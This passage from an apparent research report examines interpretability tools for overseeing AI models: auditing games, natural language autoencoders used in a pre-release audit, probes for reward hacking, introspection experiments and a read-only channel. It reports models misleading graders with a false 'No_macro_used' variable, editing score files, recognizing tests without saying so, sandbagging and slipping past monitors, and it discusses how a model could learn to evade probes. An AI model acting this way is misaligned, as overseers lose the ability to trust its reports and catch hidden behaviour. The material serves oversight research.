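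A more capable agent might close part of the gap, as Sheshadri and colleagues acknowledge. Claude Haiku 4.5 is a small model, and it could use their tools' output only after several rounds of filtering. A better agent would probably use the black-box tools better too, so it is hard to predict which kind of tool would improve more.

### Behaviours that nobody planted

Training a model on one narrow subject may make its internals unusually easy to read. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) compared models' activations before and after such training and found strong traces of the subject, even on the first few words of random text. A tool that finds a planted flaw may be picking up these traces, and a flaw that arose gradually in ordinary training might not leave any.

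Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, tested tools on behaviours that nobody had planted. They ran models on tens of thousands of prompts, mostly from real users, and had an AI agent look for odd responses and change the prompts to find out what caused them. In one case, Gemma-3-27B explained a short program containing a function whose parameters were named "max" and "min", and gave the wrong range of results in 26 of 30 responses. When the agent renamed the parameters "a" and "b", the error appeared in 1 of 30. The original names had apparently led the model to misinterpret the function.

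Another model then predicted the effects of such changes. It read the original conversation and a claim that a particular edit would change the behaviour, and gave the probability that the claim was true. A claim counted as true if the edit had changed the frequency of the behaviour by at least 50 percentage points, and as false if the change was at most 15 points. Some predictors could also make up to five calls to a verbalizer, a natural language autoencoder or a sparse autoencoder. All three kinds of tool had helped in earlier auditing games.

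None of the tools improved predictions beyond what reading the conversation allowed. This held for both of the models under study and for predictors running on Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, so a weak agent is an unlikely explanation. The predictors did take the tools' output into account. For the parameter-name error, the natural language autoencoder described the model as "likely generating a random integer between min and max", which helped the predictor see that the names caused the error. But in other cases the output left out the relevant fact or was misleading, which cancelled the gains. The output usually mentioned both the feature of the prompt and the behaviour, which the predictor could already see in the text, but almost never stated that one caused the other. Among the edits that did change the behaviour, the natural language autoencoder made the causal link explicit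 for only 0.6%.

An overseer wouldn't need a tool for this task, because anyone who can prompt the model can make the edit and see what happens. Overseers want tools for questions that such an experiment can't settle, such as whether a model believed its actions were permitted. Karvonen and colleagues think tools may do better on sophisticated behaviour of that kind than on coding mistakes, but they don't find the null result encouraging. They advise treating causal claims based on the tools as only suggestive. They also point out that most interpretability case studies that developers publish with new models lack a comparison with someone who read only the transcript. Without that comparison, readers can't tell how much the activations added.

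### What the games leave untested

A game with a known answer can show that an auditor missed something, which an ordinary audit can't. It is less useful for judging how much to trust a model that has passed. Suppose that half of all models had a hidden behaviour, and that an audit found it 58% of the time, as AuditBench's best tool did, and never raised a false alarm. A model that passed would still have about a 30% chance of hiding something. If the audit found the behaviour only 22.2% of the time, the average success rate for AuditBench's hardest group, that chance would be 44%.

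Real audits raise false alarms, which AuditBench doesn't measure. Every model in it has a planted behaviour, and a run can succeed with nine wrong guesses alongside the right one. Treutlein and colleagues included two harmless models, and their human auditor gave each less than a 50% chance of being a saboteur. Auditors did much worse in the UK AI Security Institute's game on deliberate underperformance. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) reports that the auditors classified one of five models correctly in the first phase and two of five in the second.

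The answer key can also be incomplete. Sheshadri and colleagues searched 11,060 of their agents' investigations for behaviour they hadn't planted, and in about a fifth they found replies in which the model also invented the user's next message. They traced this to faulty training data, retrained the affected models and repeated the experiments. An agent that reported the fault would have earned no credit, although the discovery would have been useful in a real audit. In Anthropic's 2025 rerun, scores may instead be too high, because the researchers developed their agents on the same game they used to test them. Those agents also had difficulties that people wouldn't have, such as losing track of a long investigation, so their results may not apply to people using the tools.

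The games provide very little evidence about the second and third premises, that the system can't control the reading and that nobody changes the system to suit it. The audited models had no interpretability tools of their own. Treutlein and colleagues did not train their saboteurs to hide. AuditBench's models learned to avoid confessing in words, but they were not trained against a probe or a sparse autoencoder. Even so, white-box tools stopped helping on the models trained more strongly not to confess. That training may have changed the activations the tools read, or it may have made the agent's follow-up questions less productive, and the success rates don't distinguish the two. To find out whether one-sided access protects the overseer, researchers would have to run the same audit twice, once on a model that knows nothing about the tools and once on a model that has studied them or trained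 against them.

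## Reading Claude Opus 4.6 before release with natural language autoencoders

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues at Anthropic used a natural language autoencoder to examine Claude Opus 4.6 before its release. Because nobody knows the right answer in advance when auditing a real model, they had to use other evidence to work out whether the tool's readings were correct. They described the method and parts of the audit in a May 2026 paper that Evan Hubinger co-wrote.

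### From an activation to text and back

A natural language autoencoder pairs a verbalizer with a second language model, the reconstructor, which receives only the verbalizer's description and tries to reproduce the activation. Each training step goes as follows:

1. The researchers run text through the target model and save an activation vector *h* from one layer, usually past the middle of the network.
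2. They insert *h* into the verbalizer's prompt, and the verbalizer writes a description *z* of up to about 500 tokens.
3. The reconstructor reads *z* and outputs a vector *ĥ*.
4. The error is the squared distance between the two vectors, ‖*h* − *ĥ*‖². Training adjusts the reconstructor to reduce the error and uses reinforcement learning to reward the verbalizer for descriptions that lead to small errors.

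The target model doesn't change. The researchers measure success by the fraction of variance explained:

FVE = 1 − (average error) / (average squared distance of the activations from their mean)

A reconstructor that always returned the mean activation would score 0, and a perfect one would score 1. The paper's autoencoders reached 0.6 to 0.8.

Both models start as copies of the target, but an unmodified copy produces nonsense when a raw activation replaces a word in its input. So before reinforcement learning, the researchers cut off passages of text at random points and asked Claude Opus 4.5 what a language model would be "thinking about" at each cut. They trained the verbalizer to produce these guesses from the activations, and the reconstructor to produce the activations from the guesses. This brought the score to between 0.3 and 0.4.

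In one example, the researchers gave Opus 4.6 the first line of a couplet, about a man who saw a carrot and "had to grab it". The verbalizer's description of the activation at the line break mentioned a rabbit several times. Opus 4.6 then ended its second line with "rabbit", so it had apparently chosen the rhyme before it began the line.

### Why a close reconstruction does not make the text true

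The error measures only the distance between two vectors, so the description doesn't have to be true or even readable, and the two models could in principle develop a private code. In some early runs without the practice stage, the descriptions turned into garbled text while the reconstructions improved. To check the finished autoencoders for a private code, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues paraphrased descriptions, shuffled their points and translated them into French. The reconstructions got only slightly worse, so the ordinary meaning of the words carries most of the information.

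A readable description can be false, because the reconstructor only has to produce a vector close to the original. For a passage about Korean historical records, the verbalizer named a chronicle that the passage didn't mention, but the wrong name would still point the reconstructor towards Korean history. *AI safety tests have a new problem*, The Decoder's news report on the paper, puts accuracy at about 64% for claims about general topics and 24% for specific quotes or numbers. Claims that recur at neighbouring tokens are more likely to be true. Deleting a true claim also tends to harm the reconstruction more than deleting a false one, but the difference is too noisy to determine whether any single claim is true.

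These checks work for claims about the input, because anyone can compare those with the text. Claims about the model's internal state, such as "the model suspects a test", matter more to an overseer but can't be checked this way. The researchers tested some of these claims by changing the model's activations. They edited the carrot description, replacing "rabbit" with "mouse" and "habit" with "house", and ran the original and edited versions through the reconstructor. They then added the difference between the two vectors to the model's activation at the line break. The new rhyme appeared in about half of the attempts.

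A second intervention is more convincing because the edited words did not appear in the model's answer. A user asked Opus 4.6 for a random odd number, but the system prompt contained a formula that rewarded even ones. The model almost always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward, although the verbalizer's descriptions mentioned it. When the researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the descriptions and applied the difference in the same way, the model gave odd numbers more often than it did after a random change of the same kind. The result is fragile, because the model's choice depended on small details of the prompt and the researchers could not reproduce the set-up through Anthropic's public service.

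Even an accurate description leaves out part of the activation. At a score of 0.7, the reconstruction misses 30% of the variance. The score also weights each part of an activation by its size, not its importance for safety, so a description could omit a small component that marks an instruction as illegitimate and the score would barely drop.

### Findings that the auditors could check

The audit's best-supported finding concerns why early versions of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian, Arabic or another language. In one conversation, the descriptions referred to Russian well before the user mentioned vodka, and the model still replied in Russian when the researchers changed "vodka" to "champagne". The model seemed to be treating the user as a Russian speaker writing in English. This suggested that some training examples paired a prompt translated into English with an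 answer left in its original language. The researchers later found such examples, so they could confirm this without the tool.

In another case, an overseer could easily misinterpret the descriptions. The researchers asked the model to solve an arithmetic problem with a code tool rigged to return 492 instead of the correct 491. The model reported 491 and didn't mention the discrepancy. Some descriptions referred to deception, but only at the token where the model gave its answer. The researchers concluded that the model had registered the mismatch rather than planned to deceive. A second method, which traces how sparse-autoencoder entries influence an output, indicated that the model had worked out 491 before it called the tool and then relied on that answer.

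In the audit of a later model, Claude Mythos Preview, the evidence of deception was stronger. The model was told not to use macros in a task, but it used one anyway and added a variable called "No_macro_used", set to true. The descriptions of its activations presented the variable as a trick to mislead whoever graded the work. Nothing in the model's written output described it that way. An overseer could have caught the false statement by reading the code, but the activations added evidence about whether it was a mistake or an attempt to avoid detection.

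### Signs that the model recognized tests

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is being tested, and it is unverbalized if the model doesn't write it down. It can invalidate a safety test, because the model may behave well only when it thinks it is being tested. According to The Decoder, OpenAI and the research organisation Apollo Research found that models covertly broke rules more often when mentions of being tested were removed from their written reasoning, and less often when such mentions were added.

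One of Anthropic's tests checks whether the model will blackmail an engineer named Kyle after learning that he plans to shut it down and is having an affair. In the transcript Fraser-Taliente and colleagues present, Opus 4.6 declined, and its reasoning did not mention a test. The verbalizer's text included the phrase "this feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me". If that description is right, the refusal is weaker evidence about what the model would do to a real engineer.

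The researchers then looked for the same signs in seven alignment evaluations and nine capability evaluations. They picked 50 random tokens from the model's side of each transcript, generated a description for each token, and had an automated grader look for references to a test. They counted a transcript as showing awareness if the grader found such a reference in at least one description. Two of the researchers graded 186 descriptions by hand and agreed with the grader on 97% of them.

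By this measure, awareness exceeded 5% on 10 of the 16 evaluations. On seven of those, the model never mentioned a test in writing. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), a summary for general readers, reports rates of 16% on a test of destructive actions while coding and 26% on SWE-bench Verified, a widely used set of programming problems. The rate was below 1% in ordinary conversations on claude.ai.

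The 5% line comes from a comparison with Anthropic's own use of Claude for programming, where the method flagged two of 50 transcripts. Both were conversations about designing evaluations, so the descriptions may have reflected the topic rather than any suspicion. With only 50 transcripts, the true false-alarm rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.5% to 14%. Scores just above 5% are weak evidence, but 26% is hard to explain as noise. Small errors also add up, because one positive description is enough to flag a transcript. If the method wrongly flagged one token in a thousand, it would wrongly flag about 5% of transcripts.

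Sampling can also miss awareness. If signs of it appeared at 1% of a transcript's tokens, 50 random tokens would include one only about 40% of the time. This may partly explain why, on the blackmail test, the tool detected awareness less often than the model wrote about being in a test. But even at tokens right next to the written suspicion, the tool's descriptions often didn't mention it, and the researchers do not fully understand why.

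Nobody can observe what the model believed, so the researchers checked whether the measure changed when they changed the situation. When they added a vector associated with being tested to the activations, the measure rose on all six evaluations they tried. It fell when they subtracted the vector. This shows that the verbalizer can read the representation, but it is weaker evidence that the representation amounts to a belief. As a more natural check, the researchers rewrote the prompts, for example by turning a multiple-choice chemistry question into a message from someone who had just made a compound in the lab and wanted help identifying it. Across eleven evaluations, the measure stayed the same or fell, although several of the differences were small enough to be due to chance.

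These results can be used to compare tests, but not to determine how strongly the model suspected any one of them. A score of 20% does not mean that the model believed it was in a test 20% of the time. The model may also recognize a test without behaving differently. Some descriptions of SWE-bench transcripts mentioned the benchmark by name, which might mean only that the problems looked familiar.

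An overseer could also ask the model afterward whether the transcript came from a test. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues accept that this might work, but give two reasons to prefer reading activations. A model that rereads the whole transcript could notice clues it missed the first time, and a deceptive model could lie. Both reasons are sensible, but only a direct comparison would show how much the activations add when a model answers honestly.

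### Auditing agents with and without the training data

The researchers also returned to the hidden-objective game, in which a model exploits the known biases of reward models and hides this. The target was a version of Claude Haiku 3.5. The auditor was an agent based on Claude Sonnet 4.6, which they chose because it didn't know about the original game. To win, the agent had to discover that the model was knowingly exploiting documented biases, not just spot one odd habit, such as putting chocolate in every recipe.

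According to Anthropic, agents without access to the training data won 12–15% of the time with a natural language autoencoder and less than 3% of the time without one, even when they had other interpretability tools. In a typical win, the agent got the model to put chocolate in a recipe and then read descriptions of the activations across the reply. Some of these descriptions labelled the behaviour as a known reward-model bias. A sparse autoencoder trained on the same generic text had an entry for chocolate in recipes but none for the idea that connected the model's habits.

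Agents that could search all of the training data won more often with the autoencoder than without it. Agents that could search only the first stage of training, which contained the invented documents about biases, did well with search alone, and the autoencoder did not help them. They even beat agents with the full data, which mostly searched later training because they expected the problem to come from there.

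The 12–15% figure may be optimistic for a real audit. Earlier research on the same game had found a relevant signal just before the middle of the network, so the researchers trained their autoencoder at that layer. The output of another autoencoder, trained two thirds of the way through the network, included terms for individual biases but never terms about reward models. An auditor looking for an unknown flaw would not have earlier research to show which layer to use. The researchers also changed the game's scoring rules to give credit for evidence from the model's internals, because they thought the old rules undervalued it.

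### A reader that starts as a copy of the model

Only Anthropic had access to the autoencoder during the audit; Opus 4.6 did not. However, the autoencoder itself began as a version of the model it was used to read. Anthropic usually builds its autoencoders from a snapshot of the model taken just before or early in reinforcement learning, and they seem to work on other versions of the same model. This resembles Hubinger's idea of using an earlier checkpoint to inspect a later one, although here nobody has first established that the earlier version is trustworthy.

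Starting the verbalizer as a copy of the model it reads helps because the copy already uses similar internal representations. In the hidden-objective game, the verbalizer sometimes named the invented Oxford study that the model had learned from, even though the study did not appear in the autoencoder's training text. The copy had kept the model's knowledge of the study, and training the copy to describe activations brought that knowledge out. A verbalizer built from an unrelated model would presumably have had to learn from scratch to connect the activations with the study.

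A copy may also share the original model's blind spots. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues raise the possibility that some information in activations is "unverbalizable", meaning that the model cannot put it into words. For example, a model with a backdoor may be unable to state the trigger for its bad behaviour, even though other tools can detect the trigger. A verbalizer built from that model might be unable to state it either, and the overseer would see a fluent description with nothing suspicious in it.

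The other worry is that the verbalizer, as a copy of the original model, inherits any motive to conceal. The researchers argue that training works against this, because the verbalizer earns more reward the more fully it describes the activation, including anything the original model would have hidden. The hidden-objective game gives this argument some support, since the verbalizer came from a model trained in concealment and still revealed the secret in some of its descriptions. But that model had learned to keep the secret in conversation and had no training in hiding it from a reader of its activations.

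The method depends on Claude for more than the verbalizer. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote the practice summaries, Claude Haiku 4.5 checked the descriptions for false claims, Claude Sonnet 4.6 ran the audits in the game and Claude Opus 4.6 graded the reports. If these models tend to overlook the same things, several steps could miss them. The researchers reduce this risk by checking findings with methods that don't rely on a language model's judgement, such as searching the training data. Probes are also less likely to produce made-up details, since they only compute a weighted sum.

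Anthropic keeps the autoencoders for its own models private but has published the method, the training code and working autoencoders for several openly available models. Other researchers can therefore test the tool, which is important given its error rates. The paper will probably also be in later models' training data, but whether that would help them evade the tool depends on how well they can control their activations.

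Developers could also weaken the tool through the way they use it. Removing the faulty translated examples would correct the cause of a problem without training the model towards cleaner descriptions. Rewriting a test until the tool stops finding test awareness is riskier, because the model might still recognize the test in a way the tool can't detect.

### Why developers want these readings now

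Developers have so far relied mostly on what models write. In OpenAI's *Evaluating chain of thought monitorability*, monitors that read the chain of thought did far better than monitors that saw only actions and final answers. Most leading reasoning models were fairly easy to monitor this way. OpenAI also tested whether models could control what they wrote in their chains of thought. The models did poorly, which OpenAI took as good news because a model that can't control its reasoning text may not be able to hide things from a monitor.

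GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, did worse on both counts. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), Astra is better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, at controlling its chain of thought and less likely to include incriminating information in it. When researchers pushed Astra to evade monitoring, it could deliberately underperform on evaluations without being detected, and it sometimes got past OpenAI's internal monitors on sabotage tasks. OpenAI found no sign of hidden messages in the text and thinks the danger may largely be limited to tasks that need little reasoning.

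Most of these findings come from tests in which researchers told the model to evade the monitors, so they show an ability rather than a tendency. OpenAI also describes Astra as better aligned. In a simulation with more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, it received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol. But if the flags came from a monitor that reads the chain of thought, as OpenAI's internal monitoring does, some of the drop could come from the decline in monitorability. A measure that doesn't depend on the model's writing would help distinguish better alignment from lower monitorability. OpenAI concludes that developers need auditing methods that go beyond the chain of thought.

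Anthropic's interpretability team has made a similar change, moving from trying to understand networks completely to work that could improve safety within about 18 months. Lindsey (2026) explains why in *Interpretability team priorities update*. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, so tools that read activations are more urgent. The team also has to investigate real misconduct, including attacks on outside computer systems, and those investigations often depend on what a model was "thinking" when it acted.

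The UK AI Security Institute published *Loss of Oversight*, by Taylor and colleagues, before either company reported these results. It identifies more than twenty ways in which oversight could get worse. For example, models could learn to recognize and game tests, or store memories as vectors instead of text. UK AISI's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?* adds that existing techniques largely work on today's systems, but some loss of oversight could go unnoticed because developers don't routinely track the properties that oversight relies on. The experts the institute interviewed disagreed about whether future models will do all their reasoning internally. If they do, overseers will have no chain of thought to read, and activations will be among the few remaining sources of evidence.

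Some of the pressure comes from developers' own choices. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, warns in its *Issue Brief on Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2026) that technical and commercial pressures could end the usefulness of written reasoning. Its example is process supervision, in which developers reward the steps of a model's reasoning as well as the answer. This might make a model safer but could also make its chain of thought less informative, a trade-off the Forum accepts might be worthwhile.

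### Goodfire's probes for reward hacking

Natural language autoencoders require too much compute to replace chain-of-thought monitoring. Describing every token of a 10,000-token transcript would take about five million tokens of output, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider it impractical to do this for much longer transcripts. They also rule out running the tool on every token during a model's reinforcement learning, but think probes might be practical for that purpose.

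Goodfire's *Models know when they’re reward hacking* (2026) applies probes to reward hacking, a common training problem in which a model gets a high score without doing the intended task, for example by finding the answer key or exploiting a bug in the grading program. Goodfire tested the openly available models Kimi K3, GLM 5.2 and Qwen 3.8 Max on three sets of tasks for AI agents, and reports reward hacking in 50–96% of attempts. Its examples of reward hacking include copying a remembered solution, but also reasoning about hidden tests, which a model might do without cheating.

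The researchers found a direction associated with reward hacking by subtracting the average activation for one group of simple, made-up coding examples from the average for another. To check it, they searched ordinary internet text for passages that were strong in this direction. They found one about processors designed to do well on speed tests rather than in normal use, and another about a program that hid information in images so that it could cheat at its task. The direction therefore seems to represent something like gaming a measure, not just a feature of the coding examples.

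Goodfire reports that its probes caught cases that chain-of-thought monitors missed and worked well on data unlike their training examples. The first result would support the premise that the tools reveal something outputs do not, but how strongly depends on how often the probes also flag honest work. When at least half of all attempts involve reward hacking, a monitor that flagged every attempt would catch every case and be right at least half the time. Goodfire has a commercial interest in the result because it sells an interpretability product, Silico, so replication by researchers without that interest would make the claim more persuasive.

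Goodfire proposes monitoring every training run with such probes. A developer could use the flags to find tasks that are impossible or badly graded, and repair them before training continues. Repairing the tasks removes the incentive to cheat without rewarding the model for a low probe score. Goodfire also suggests stopping attempts while the model is cheating. If the developer then rewards only the attempts that weren't stopped, this trains the model against the probe, because cheating earns a reward only when the probe doesn't detect it.

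## Introspection experiments: what a monitored model can tell about its own internals

The argument for one-sided access assumes that the overseen system cannot predict or control what a tool will show. Neither the auditing games nor the audit of Opus 4.6 tested this assumption. If a model could observe its own activations, it might work out what a probe would show and plan around it. Asking the model doesn't establish whether it can observe them, because it has learned from human writing how people describe their thoughts and can produce such descriptions without examining its activations. To check its answers, researchers need cases in which they already know what is in the activations.

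### Concept injection

In concept injection, researchers add a known activation pattern to a model while it is running, then ask the model whether it notices anything. Lindsey (2026) used this method on nine Claude models in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, which Anthropic first published in 2025.

Lindsey computed a pattern for "bread" by recording a model's activations just before it answered "Tell me about bread" and subtracting the average for other words. Lindsey then told the model that researchers might inject "thoughts" into its network, and asked whether it detected one and what it was about. In injection trials, Lindsey added the bread pattern to the activations at one layer while the model read the question and wrote its answer. Control trials had no injection.

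A trial counted as a success if the model said it detected an injected thought and named the right concept. It also had to report the detection before writing the concept word. Otherwise it could have inferred that something was wrong from a stray "bread" in its own answer, as any reader could.

Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 succeeded in about one trial in five, and only when Lindsey chose the best strength and layer, which was roughly two thirds of the way through the network. Weak patterns usually went unnoticed, while strong ones dominated the answer. In one failed trial where the injected concept was "ocean", the model denied detecting anything and added, "The ocean remains calm and undisturbed."

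None of the nine models raised a false alarm in 100 control trials, but this doesn't rule out simpler explanations. An injection might make a model more likely to say yes to anything. To test this, Lindsey injected the same patterns while asking Opus 4.1 unrelated questions that it normally answers with "no", and it didn't say yes more often. An injection might also make the model claim a detection just to bring up the injected concept, such as bread. When Lindsey invited it to discuss any concept it liked if it detected nothing, it still reported detections in 18% of 50 trials. Random patterns were much harder to detect, and the model noticed them in only 9 of 100 trials even at a far greater strength.

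At these rates, a "yes" is strong evidence of an injection, but a "no" is weak evidence against one, because the model misses about four in five injections. The model did much worse without an explanation of the experiment. When it was asked only whether it was experiencing anything unusual, its answers suggested introspection in 2 of 50 trials.

A model that can notice an injection still can't notice a probe, because a probe only copies the activations and leaves the computation unchanged. The ability to notice injections matters more directly for tools that alter activations, such as the steering in AuditBench, because a model that notices the change may realize that someone is testing it. Lindsey's results are only indirect evidence that a model can predict a probe's reading from its own state. Such a prediction requires some access to that state, and the results suggest that this access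 exists but is unreliable.

### How training changes the answers

*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (Macar and colleagues, 2026) repeated the experiment on openly available models, mainly Gemma3-27B, with 500 concepts. The researchers compared three versions of Gemma. The base model had learned only to predict text, and the instruction-trained model had also learned to act as an assistant. They made the third version by removing the direction in the instruction-trained model's activations that leads it to refuse requests. They suspected that training models to refuse also teaches them to deny having thoughts.

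| Version of Gemma3-27B | Reports a detection when there is an injection | Reports a detection when there is none |
|---|---|---|
| Base | about 40% | 42.3% |
| Instruction-trained | 10.8% | 0% |
| Refusal direction removed | 63.8% | 7.3% |

The base model claims to detect something about equally often with and without an injection, so its answers are not evidence of one. Lindsey likewise found many false alarms in base versions of Claude. Instruction training eliminated the false alarms, and removing the refusal direction then showed that the model could detect far more than it had been reporting. With the refusal direction removed, the false-alarm rate was 7.3%, which would be a problem if injections were rare. If only one trial in a hundred had an injection, about 8% of the model's reported detections would be correct.

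The researchers also tested OLMo-3.1-32B, whose developers have released copies of the model from each stage of training. The ability first appeared after the stage that trains the model on pairs of better and worse answers. Nobody designed that stage to teach introspection, so developers can't assume that a model lacks the ability just because they didn't train for it.

Some critics think that injections simply push a model towards "yes". Macar and colleagues cite a test by Victor Godet in which injections also pushed Mistral-22B towards saying it believed that 1 + 1 = 3. To test this explanation, Macar's team subtracted one concept's vector from another's, then injected the result and its opposite separately. If detection depended on a single "yes" direction, at most one of the two injections could trigger it. Among pairs of concepts that Gemma detected easily, both injections triggered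 detection 23.3% of the time.

The researchers then traced how detection works. By default, a group of features late in the network pushes Gemma to answer "no". An injection activates many weak signals in earlier layers that together suppress these "no" features. When the researchers restored the "no" features to their normal values during an injection, detection fell from 39.5% to 10.1%. In a separate test, they started Gemma's answer with "Yes, I detect an injected thought" and had it name the concept. Restoring the same features reduced its success only from 57.7% to 46.2%, so noticing an injection and naming it rely largely on different mechanisms.

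The one-in-five rate is for models without special training. Macar and colleagues trained a single vector to add to Gemma's activations, using 400 concepts, and tested it on another 100. Detection rose by about 75 percentage points with no false alarms. They also cite Rivera and Africa, who trained models to detect up to 95.5% of injections. A developer could therefore give a model this ability with little training, and it might also improve as a side effect of other training. It is unknown whether the ability would extend to natural states such as an intention to deceive. For safety decisions, Macar and colleagues recommend treating these self-reports as an auxiliary signal rather than an authority.

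### What a model can put into words

A model that can report some of its internal states may have no access to others. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee and colleagues, 2026) separates the two with a tool called the Jacobian lens. For each layer, the researchers calculated how a small change in the activations alters the activations at the final layer, at the same token and at later ones. They averaged this effect over a thousand passages of text to get a matrix, *J*. Given an activation vector *h*, the lens scores every word in the model's vocabulary:

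scores = softmax(*W* · norm(*J h*))

Here *W* is the matrix the model uses to turn final activations into word scores. The function "norm" rescales the vector, and "softmax" turns the scores into probabilities. Because of the averaging, a high score means the activation would tend to make the model output the word in many contexts, even if the model isn't about to output it now.

Only a few of these word patterns are strongly active at once. Gurnee and colleagues use the term "J-space" for the activations that can be built from a small number of these patterns, usually no more than 25. They asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to think of a sport and then name it. Just before the answer, the lens showed "soccer". When they replaced the soccer pattern with the one for rugby, the model answered "rugby".

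To find out whether the J-space has a special role in such reports, the researchers split each concept's activation pattern in two. The part inside the J-space accounted for only 6–7% of the pattern's variance. Swapping this part brought the new concept into the model's five most likely answers in 59% of trials, compared with 5% when they swapped everything else at the same strength. The larger part still contains information about the concept, but the model makes little use of it when reporting what it is thinking.

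The model does use information outside the J-space for other purposes. The researchers showed it a passage in Spanish and replaced "Spanish" with "French" in the J-space. When asked, the model said the language was French and named Victor Hugo, instead of García Márquez, as a famous author who wrote in it. But it still continued the passage in fluent Spanish and could tell whether the passage switched languages partway through.

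The overseer can learn from both parts. Inside the J-space, the lens shows what a model could say but doesn't, including unspoken awareness that it is being evaluated. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), a summary of the research, describes a case from the audit of Opus 4.6. The model was supposed to improve a system's performance but instead edited the file containing its score. As it typed the false values, the lens showed "manipulation". Researchers had trained another model in a way that led it to sabotage code. Words such as "secretly" and "fraud" appeared in the lens at the start of that model's ordinary coding answers, but not in an unmodified model.

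These readings are useful as long as the model doesn't volunteer the same information. But because the J-space contains what a model can report, a deceptive model might also be able to identify what the lens would show. Evaluators should have a more reliable advantage outside the J-space, because a probe trained on whole activation vectors can use the other 93% of a concept's pattern, which the model can't readily describe. Models can also influence their own activations, though imperfectly and, according to Anthropic, less strongly outside the J-space.

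Unfortunately, this more secure part, outside the J-space, may reveal less about deception. When the researchers removed the most active J-space patterns throughout a text, Sonnet 4.5 could still classify sentiment and answer multiple-choice questions, but its performance on multi-step reasoning dropped to nearly zero. A plan to mislead an overseer would presumably take several steps of reasoning. If so, much of it would pass through the J-space, where the model has the best access to it. But if deceiving had become a habit that no longer required planning, an overseer might find evidence of it only outside the J-space.

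An overseer's questions can also change what a model is able to report. When Sonnet 4.5 continued a text with lines of a fixed width, it broke its own lines in about the right place, but no number appeared in the J-space. When the researchers asked how long the lines were, the number appeared there and the model reported it. Asking about a hidden state may therefore make the model able to report it. Reading the model's internals before asking would avoid this.

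The division is approximate. The lens detects only concepts that correspond to a single token, so a model might be able to describe something the lens misses. Neel Nanda, who leads language-model interpretability at Google DeepMind, replicated some of the findings on an openly available model. But anyone who relies on the unreported part for oversight would still have to show that the particular model they oversee can't report it.

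### What the system would gain and the overseer would lose

If a model has partial access to its own state, interpretability tools could fill in the rest and make its self-reports more reliable. Lindsey suggests that as models get better at introspection, the main use of interpretability may be to check what they say about themselves. For example, an overseer could ask the bank's drafting model whether it believed a promise it made to a customer, then compare the answer with a probe's score.

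The overseer can run this check without giving the model the tool. It works better if the overseer gets the model's answer first and keeps the score private, because a model that has seen the score can adjust its answer to match, and their agreement then proves very little.

Agreement between a model's report and a tool's reading can mislead even when the model hasn't seen the reading. In another of Lindsey's experiments, the researchers made Opus 4.1 respond to an unrelated sentence with the word "bread", then asked whether it had meant to say that. It called the word an accident. But when they also injected the bread pattern into its activations before the word appeared, it tended to say the word was intentional and made up a reason. A tool reading those activations would also have detected "bread", which would have supported the model's false account of where the word came from.

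A model could also use readings to correct itself. In Brodsky's *When AI models begin to notice their own thoughts*, published by IBM, IBM researcher Karthikeyan Natesan Ramamurthy says that if a model can recognize its own "bad thought", someone can stop that thought before it reaches the user. If the drafting model received a probe's warning that its reply was false, it might check the customer's file and correct the reply. This would be faster than waiting for a person and could catch unintentional mistakes.

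But every flag also gives the model information about the probe, and revising a reply until the flag disappears has the same weakness as training against a reading. Showing the model only "flagged" or "not flagged" instead of a numerical score slows this down, but a model that drafts thousands of replies could still learn a lot. If the developer later trains the model on the revised replies, the effect carries over into new conversations. The overseer could limit the damage by checking a sample of the revised replies with a second tool that never gives the model feedback. Kush Varshney, also at IBM, argues in Brodsky's article that people must interpret what a model reports about itself, because self-analysis without oversight can be misleading.

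Developers may be able to get some of this benefit without showing the model any readings. Gurnee and colleagues trained a model on what it would say if someone interrupted a task and asked it to reflect on its conduct. The model then behaved dishonestly less often, even though they never trained it on its conduct in the task. Words such as "honest" and "integrity" appeared in its J-space during the tasks, and removing those patterns undid most of the improvement. The result is encouraging, but it also means training on a model's words can change what the lens shows. Before treating "honest" in the J-space as evidence of good conduct, an overseer would need to check that it still affected the model's behaviour.

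Withholding interpretability tools from AI systems makes it harder to meet the need for automated safety researchers, which have to know how the tools work. Models already do some of this research. For *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, Claude Opus 4.5 labeled Gemma's features based on the texts that activated them most strongly, and Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, helped write the experiment code. People chose the questions, designed the experiments and drew the conclusions. A ban on sharing the tools would make even this assistance difficult and would rule out a system that ran whole investigations by itself.

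In exchange, the overseer gives up some secrecy, because a model that helps find weaknesses in a probe learns those weaknesses, just as Hubinger's debaters learn which patterns get caught when they inspect each other. This kind of knowledge may also improve a model's access to its own states. Macar and colleagues describe an experiment by Pearson-Vogel and colleagues in which a prompt with accurate information about how introspection works raised a Qwen model's detection of injected concepts from 0.3% to 39.9%. That is a large increase for a change that required no training, though detecting an injection is not the same as evading a probe.

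The developer can reduce the loss by having the research model study a different model, as Claude did with Gemma. The research model then learns the method without seeing readings of its own activations. This protects a probe's exact weights and threshold, but not the general approach, since concept injection works on Claude, Gemma and Qwen. The protection also weakens if the two models are closely related, which is likely when a company uses its current model to examine the next one.

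### A read-only channel

Some of these losses occur because readings find their way back to the model. Tong and Yu (2026), in *Bypass Observation*, propose a permanent channel that carries information in one direction only. They would attach a small decoder to selected layers of a model. If *h*ₗ is the activation at layer *l*, the model computes the next layer as usual and the decoder produces a separate output, *y*ₗ:

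*h*ₗ₊₁ = *F*ₗ(*h*ₗ)

*y*ₗ = Decode(*O*ₗ(*h*ₗ))

The model's computation, *F*ₗ, never receives *y*ₗ, so attaching the decoder doesn't change the model's answer, and the model can't respond to the reading while it writes. Tong and Yu compare the decoder's output to subtitles, which can be edited without changing what happens in the film. By contrast, a model does read its earlier chain of thought as it continues reasoning.

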